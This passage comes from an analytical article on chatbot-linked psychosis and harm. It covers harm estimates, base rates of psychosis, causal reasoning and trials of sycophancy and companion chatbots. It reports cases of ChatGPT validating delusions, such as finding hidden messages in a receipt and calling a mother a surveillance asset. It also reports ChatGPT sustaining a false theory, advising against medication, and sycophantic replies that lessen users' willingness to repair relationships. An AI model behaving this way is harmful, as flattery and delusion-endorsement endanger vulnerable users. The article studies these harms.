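To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiply these conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI would consider undesired. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, undesired replies rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while undesired replies grew by a factor of 1.7, so harm per conversation fell. They call this combination "mitigating". They would have called it "escalating" if harm per conversation had risen along with exposure.

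To allow for uncertainty, a program varies the estimates at random, mostly within a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. By the paper's formulas, about 82% of these random variations come out as "mitigating". The program then moves some of that share to "unclassifiable" because the direction of the trend is uncertain. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Because of this adjustment, the 58.6% isn't simply the probability that chatbots became safer.

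### How secure is "mitigating"?

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by an assumed share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back that share, which was 60% in 2024 and averaged about 33% in 2025. Errors in the number of users largely cancel out, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed improvement in replies.

The assumed shares come from OpenAI's tests, which deliberately use difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Error rates also vary from test to test. The August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time on the suicide and self-harm test in OpenAI's October post, but 13% and 20% on two self-harm tests in the addendum.

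The table shows the verdict under other assumptions, with the paper's formulas and margins of uncertainty unchanged. The last three columns are rounded.

| Assumption | Undesired share, 2024 to 2025 | Undesired replies, 2024 to 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 60% to 33% | 2.4 to 4 million | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Real failure rates are a tenth of the assumed ones | 6% to 3.3% | 0.24 to 0.4 million | 59% | 32% | 10% |
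| Only ChatGPT improved, and other chatbots had a third of the conversations | 60% to 42% | 2.4 to 5.1 million | 34% | 55% | 12% |
| GPT-4o failed 17% of the time | 17% to 14% | 0.7 to 1.7 million | 13% | 79% | 8% |

If the tests exaggerate every failure rate equally, the number of bad replies is wrong but the verdict doesn't change. Errors that affect one period or company more than another are a bigger problem. In the third row, "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely verdict. This scenario is plausible for 2025. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of them. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Other companies' chatbots have clearly improved too, but some of that improvement came after 2025.

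The 17% in the last row is calculated from OpenAI's results. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the October version failed 8% of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 17%, far less than the assumed 60%. This calculation mixes results from different sets of conversations, so 17% isn't a better estimate than 60%, but the gap shows how much the choice of test matters.

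Harm per conversation would have risen if fewer than a third of replies in 2024 were undesired and the 2025 estimate was right. OpenAI published no comparable results for models before GPT-4o. But in *DelusionEval*, the older GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm even less often than GPT-4o, so it is unlikely that replies were much safer in 2024. Replies probably did improve, but the evidence for that comes from the model tests. The method is more useful for showing that total harm can grow while each conversation becomes safer. By its estimates, undesired replies increased by 1.6 million in a year, though nobody knows how many of them hurt anyone.

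### Why a share of patients isn't a rate among users

The 28 Vanderbilt cases make up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients in that study, but this isn't the rate of harm among chatbot users, because the total includes patients who never used a chatbot. If half the patients had used one, the rate among users would be 0.026%. Both figures count only cases that someone wrote down, and they describe psychiatric patients, not the general public.

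In the Danish study, 38 of 53,974 patients (0.07%) had notes over nearly three years that suggested harm of any kind. OpenAI also reports a figure of 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is the share of users whose messages in one week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### What would give a real rate

**Repeated population surveys** could measure the more common harms, such as dependence or lost sleep. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had received emotional support from a chatbot. This measures use, but a similar survey could ask about harm every year, and its wording must stay the same for the results to be comparable. For example, a Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from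 another would suggest a fall in use even if use hadn't changed.

Surveys are much worse at measuring rare harms. If one user in 1,000 has a serious breakdown each year, a survey of 1,500 users will include one or two of them. If 1% of respondents tick the wrong box, the survey will also count 15 false cases. Even with perfect answers, estimating the rate to within a fifth would take about 100,000 users. People who have died or are in hospital also can't respond.

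**Routine clinical questions** would suit these rarer harms. Clinics in one region could ask every patient with a first psychotic episode how much they had used a chatbot beforehand, and record the answer even when the use seemed harmless. A local survey would estimate how many adults use chatbots heavily, which is needed to calculate a rate. Suppose a region has a million adults, of whom 50,000 use chatbots heavily, and 300 people a year have a first episode, including 30 heavy users. The yearly rate would be 60 episodes per 100,000 heavy users and about 28 per 100,000 other adults. Those rates wouldn't establish why the two groups differ.

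Audited company data could show how often particular kinds of conversation occur. Outside auditors would check random samples of the conversations a company's detector flagged and those it didn't, then publish the detector's error rates. Companies should report results separately for minors and heavy users.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already given an outside group, Transluce, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce published a dataset based on it, along with a template of its legal agreements with the companies. It used the information to make its simulated users more realistic, but auditors could negotiate similar access to measure how common the harm is. Current law alone won't produce these figures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to publish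 them, and California's law covers only extreme events such as catastrophic harm.

Companies should start recording monthly totals of flagged conversations now, because the totals may be impossible to reconstruct later. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations for their trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A company could track a trend in ordinary conversations without storing private chats for years by running the same detector on a random sample each month and keeping only the totals. When it introduces a better detector, it should run both for a few months so that a change in measurement isn't mistaken for a change in users.

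## Can a case show that the chatbot caused the harm?

Even an accurate rate of harmful conversations wouldn't show that chatbots cause the harm, because people also become psychotic without using one. "The chatbot caused it" can mean at least three things, depending on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

| Claim | Without the chatbot | Evidence against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
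| It started the episode | The person would have stayed well | Symptoms that began before the conversations |
| It made the episode worse | The person would have become ill, but less severely, for less time or with less damage | Similar patients who do just as badly without a chatbot |
| It only supplied the theme | The person would have been just as ill, with delusions about something else | Replies that changed what the person did, such as refusing treatment |

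A claim that someone would have stayed well without the chatbot needs a time limit. The 13-year-old in Aquilina's report had a family history of mood disorder and might have developed bipolar disorder at 16 anyway. If the chatbot brought her illness forward by three years, it started this episode but didn't cause the disorder.

The Vanderbilt study does not show how often each claim is true. Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an amplifier in most cases, but they had counted patients as cases only if clinicians' notes described chatbot use that worsened the psychosis.

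### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept that every chat log is genuine and still deny that chatbots made anyone ill. The argument has three premises: the content of delusions reflects current technology, illness can lead people to use chatbots heavily, and some episodes will coincide with chatbot use by chance. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson defend only the first.

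Delusions featured new technologies long before chatbots existed. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins with an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In an American outpatient programme, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024 (margin of error 1% to 31%). Most of the reported chatbot cases came later, so psychiatrists should have expected more delusions about AI even if chatbots were harmless.

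The best evidence for this premise comes from patients who had delusions about the internet without ever having used it or a computer. In those cases the technology can only have supplied a theme. But the same history includes three previously well people in Israel whose psychosis seemed related to their internet use. All three were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and had little experience with technology. Three cases can't establish a cause, but they leave open the possibility that a technology could both supply the theme of a delusion and help bring it on.

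The premise about heavy use is plausible mainly because mania can lead people to use a chatbot more. If illness increases use, heavy use and psychosis will occur together more often than by chance, even if the chatbot has no effect on the illness. A correlation between them is therefore weak evidence against the sceptic.

### How many episodes would happen anyway?

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of new cases and arrived at 26.6 per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, a level it reached in late February 2026 according to CTV News. With the rate rounded to 25 per 100,000, the number of first episodes to expect among them, if ChatGPT has no effect at all, is:

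900,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 225,000 a year

The margin of error on the pooled rate (22.0 to 31.7) gives a range of 198,000 to 285,000. The real uncertainty is larger because the review covered people aged 18 to 64, 79% of its studies were European, and rates varied greatly between places. The number of users is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's latest figure is 1.2 billion a week, but that this can count the same person more than once.

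Most of those 225,000 people use ChatGPT only now and then, so they would never look like chatbot cases. But if one user in a hundred talks to it for hours a day, those 9 million people would have 2,250 first episodes a year even if ChatGPT caused none of them. That is over seven times the number of cases of all kinds that the Human Line Project has collected. If all 9 million had started their heavy use during the year, about 190 would have had their first episode within a month of starting. Each would have a chat log full of strange messages, and their families would have good reason to suspect the chatbot.

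However, the lack of a visible wave of psychosis patients, a common argument for scepticism, is weak evidence that chatbots don't cause psychosis. On the same numbers, if heavy use doubled the risk, the 9 million heavy users would have another 2,250 episodes a year, but the total among all users would rise by only 1%. Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic and didn't see one, but a single clinic probably wouldn't see one even if heavy use doubled the risk.

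The calculation also covers only psychotic disorders diagnosed by a service, so it may leave out people like Allan Brooks. Augustin and colleagues suggest that previously healthy people who develop these beliefs may be better compared with people who drift into conspiracy theories or cults. Nobody knows how many people would take up a grand false theory each year without a chatbot, so there is no equivalent of the 225,000 for cases like Brooks's.

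### What a radio can't do

A chatbot can do some of the interpreting that a patient who hears messages in a radio broadcast has to do alone. Augustin and colleagues describe the former technology executive from Connecticut, who asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It replied "Great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. When his mother was angry that he had switched off a shared printer, ChatGPT suggested that her reaction was that of "someone protecting a surveillance asset".

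In this case, the log helps to divide the responsibility. The man suggested that the receipt had a hidden meaning, and ChatGPT came up with one. Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity may change the risk, and Pierre and colleagues conclude from their patient's log that ChatGPT was more than the passive object of her delusions that a television might have been.

Even if a log shows that the chatbot wrote an idea first, the user may already have had it. The executive may have suspected his mother for weeks before he typed anything about her. He might also have found her name in the receipt without help. Augustin and colleagues treat the idea that users and chatbots build delusions together as a working hypothesis, and state that no reported case has established causation.

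Researchers can at least test what a chatbot would have written if one of its earlier replies had been safer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took 482 simulated conversations, replaced one worrying chatbot reply in each with a safer version, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, and the improvement did not fade significantly over the next five turns. So one bad reply can affect several later ones. To find out whether a bad reply also affects what a person believes, researchers need human participants.

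### Testing a case like a drug reaction

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, because the patient might have become ill anyway. They ask whether the patient took the drug before becoming ill, improved after stopping it, became ill again after restarting it, and got worse on a larger dose. They also ask what else could explain the illness. The table applies these questions to the woman in Pierre and colleagues' report who was looking for her dead brother.

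| Question | What happened | How much it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did chatbot use come first? | She entered hospital hours after a sleepless night with ChatGPT | A little. She had already lost 36 hours of sleep, and early on she asked about an AI brother she was "supposed to find" |
| Did she improve on stopping? | Her delusions went away in hospital | Hardly at all. Doctors also gave her antipsychotics and a sedative for sleep, withheld her stimulant and reduced her antidepressant |
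| Did the problem return on resuming? | She went back to ChatGPT and relapsed three months after the first episode | A little. She had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the other two drugs and lost sleep while travelling |
| Did a larger dose make it worse? | She grew more convinced over a night of continuous use | A little. She was also going without sleep that night, and later had extensive conversations with ChatGPT for some time before relapsing |
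| Were there other causes? | Sleep loss, a stimulant, a history of depression and a tendency to magical thinking | A lot. Any of these could have contributed |

In this report, ChatGPT gave the woman little encouragement the second time, and by then she was using a different model. Augustin and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they say in their table of the literature that it demonstrates "relapse upon re-engagement with chatbot".

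The questions are useful because they draw attention to sleep and medication, which a reader of the chat log alone would miss. But chatbots differ from drugs in ways that make the answers harder to interpret. Unlike the contents of a tablet, ChatGPT's replies depend on what the user writes. This patient told it to use "magical realism energy", so her state of mind helped to determine what she was exposed to. A drug also leaves the body, but a belief can outlast the conversation that produced it, so the chatbot could still be a cause if a patient stays deluded after giving it up. And no doctor could ethically ask a recovered patient to start the conversation again to see whether the delusions return.

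The method works better for narrower claims. Brooks gave up his theory within about half an hour of Gemini's sceptical answer, too short a time for sleep or medication to explain the change. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's reassurance had been sustaining the belief, although he had sought a second opinion and may already have been losing confidence. It is only weak evidence of what started the belief.

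Another example is the man in Shah and Morrin's report who refused an antipsychotic after ChatGPT advised against it. Drug use probably started his episode, but if he would otherwise have accepted the medication, ChatGPT made the episode worse by delaying his treatment. A single case is much better evidence for a claim like this about one decision than for a claim about why someone became ill.

### Experiments on sycophancy

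Experiments avoid the problem of other causes by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three studies of sycophancy that do this, with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a live chatbot for eight turns. The last two columns give the difference sycophancy made on a scale from 1 to 7.

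| Set-up | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, with a live chatbot | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

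A warm tone did not change how far sycophancy shifted people's judgement of the conflict, and neither did labelling the adviser as human or AI. The shift was larger among people who saw the adviser as objective. This fits the earlier suggestion that people who treat a chatbot as an expert may be as easy to persuade as those who treat it as a friend.

The study had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism. If criticism caused most of the difference, a flattering chatbot may change people's views little, and the harm is that they miss a correction. Similarly, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on problem-solving, the less sycophantic chatbot turned more of the participants' wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

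These outcomes are very different from psychosis, since someone who feels a point more justified about a quarrel hasn't lost touch with reality. The effect was also smallest in the most realistic study. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, because the effect held across different kinds of people. That is reasonable for judgements about a quarrel, but it doesn't show that almost anyone could develop a delusion.

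Other experiments come a little closer. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so a chatbot can change even firmly held beliefs, here for the better. Augustin and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew over repeated exchanges with an AI, more than they did between people. But most such experiments are very short. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gave 557 people confirming or disconfirming feedback as they tried to discover a rule. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, whereas Brooks's conversation, by Nolan's account, lasted over 300 hours.

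### Trials of companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials with 3,534 people in which researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less and less but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the most attachment, so a chatbot can have this effect without professing love. People's beliefs about AI consciousness also shifted. Their psychosocial health did not discernibly benefit, but this doesn't show that it was harmed.

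In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people. This is evidence against the idea that any regular use isolates people, but we can't infer much from it about people who use a chatbot for ten hours a day.

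*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and compared voice with text and personal conversations with other kinds. These outcomes are common enough to study in a trial, but psychosis is too rare. At the usual rate, 3,534 people would have about 0.07 first episodes in four weeks. Even if a chatbot made psychosis ten times as likely, a trial of that size could easily have no cases.

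### Designs that could separate the explanations

For rare harms, researchers need to find differences between chatbots that the user's illness didn't produce.

Researchers could compare people who had a first psychotic episode with heavy users who stayed well. They should recruit the patients through clinics, whether or not anyone blames the chatbot, and compare chatbot replies from before the patients' first symptoms. Coders shouldn't know which logs belong to patients. If chatbots had endorsed implausible ideas for 50% of the patients and 30% of the others, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is several times the size of the Stanford collection, but a few large health systems could manage it. If researchers match the groups on hours of use, they would need a second comparison group of ordinary users to test whether long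 hours are harmful.

Comparing the same people before and after a change of model would control for differences between people that stay constant, such as family history. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026 could have served as a test if researchers had measured users' symptoms on a fixed schedule before and after the change and had the logs from both periods. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) shows why it matters to follow individuals. It compares reviews of Character.AI across versions of the app, but different people may have reviewed each version, so a change in tone doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's experience changed.

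A before-and-after study also has to allow for recovery, since people who enter it at their worst will often improve whatever model they use. Losing a favourite model can itself cause distress. The comparison is also less clear if the model changes within a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, quotes a notice that the system may switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation becomes emotional. Researchers would therefore need to know which model wrote each reply, especially in emotional conversations.

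A staggered release would control for recovery and changes in press coverage, because people with and without the new version could be compared over the same months. Suppose a less sycophantic model reaches one region in March and another in June. Among heavy users, first episodes fall from 20 to 14 a quarter in the first region and from 20 to 18 in the second. The fall is four episodes larger in the first region, so the new model seems to have prevented four episodes, but with numbers this small, chance could easily produce a difference of eight.

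To make the same proportional change convincing, the study would need about 18 times as many episodes, which would require nearly 6 million heavy users in each region at the usual rate of psychosis. The company would also have to disclose who received the model and when, and must not have chosen the first region because of problems there. Few studies could include that many users, so staggered releases would be more useful for studying more common harms, such as lost sleep or dependence. A company and an independent team could measure these with a short survey of a few thousand users in each region.
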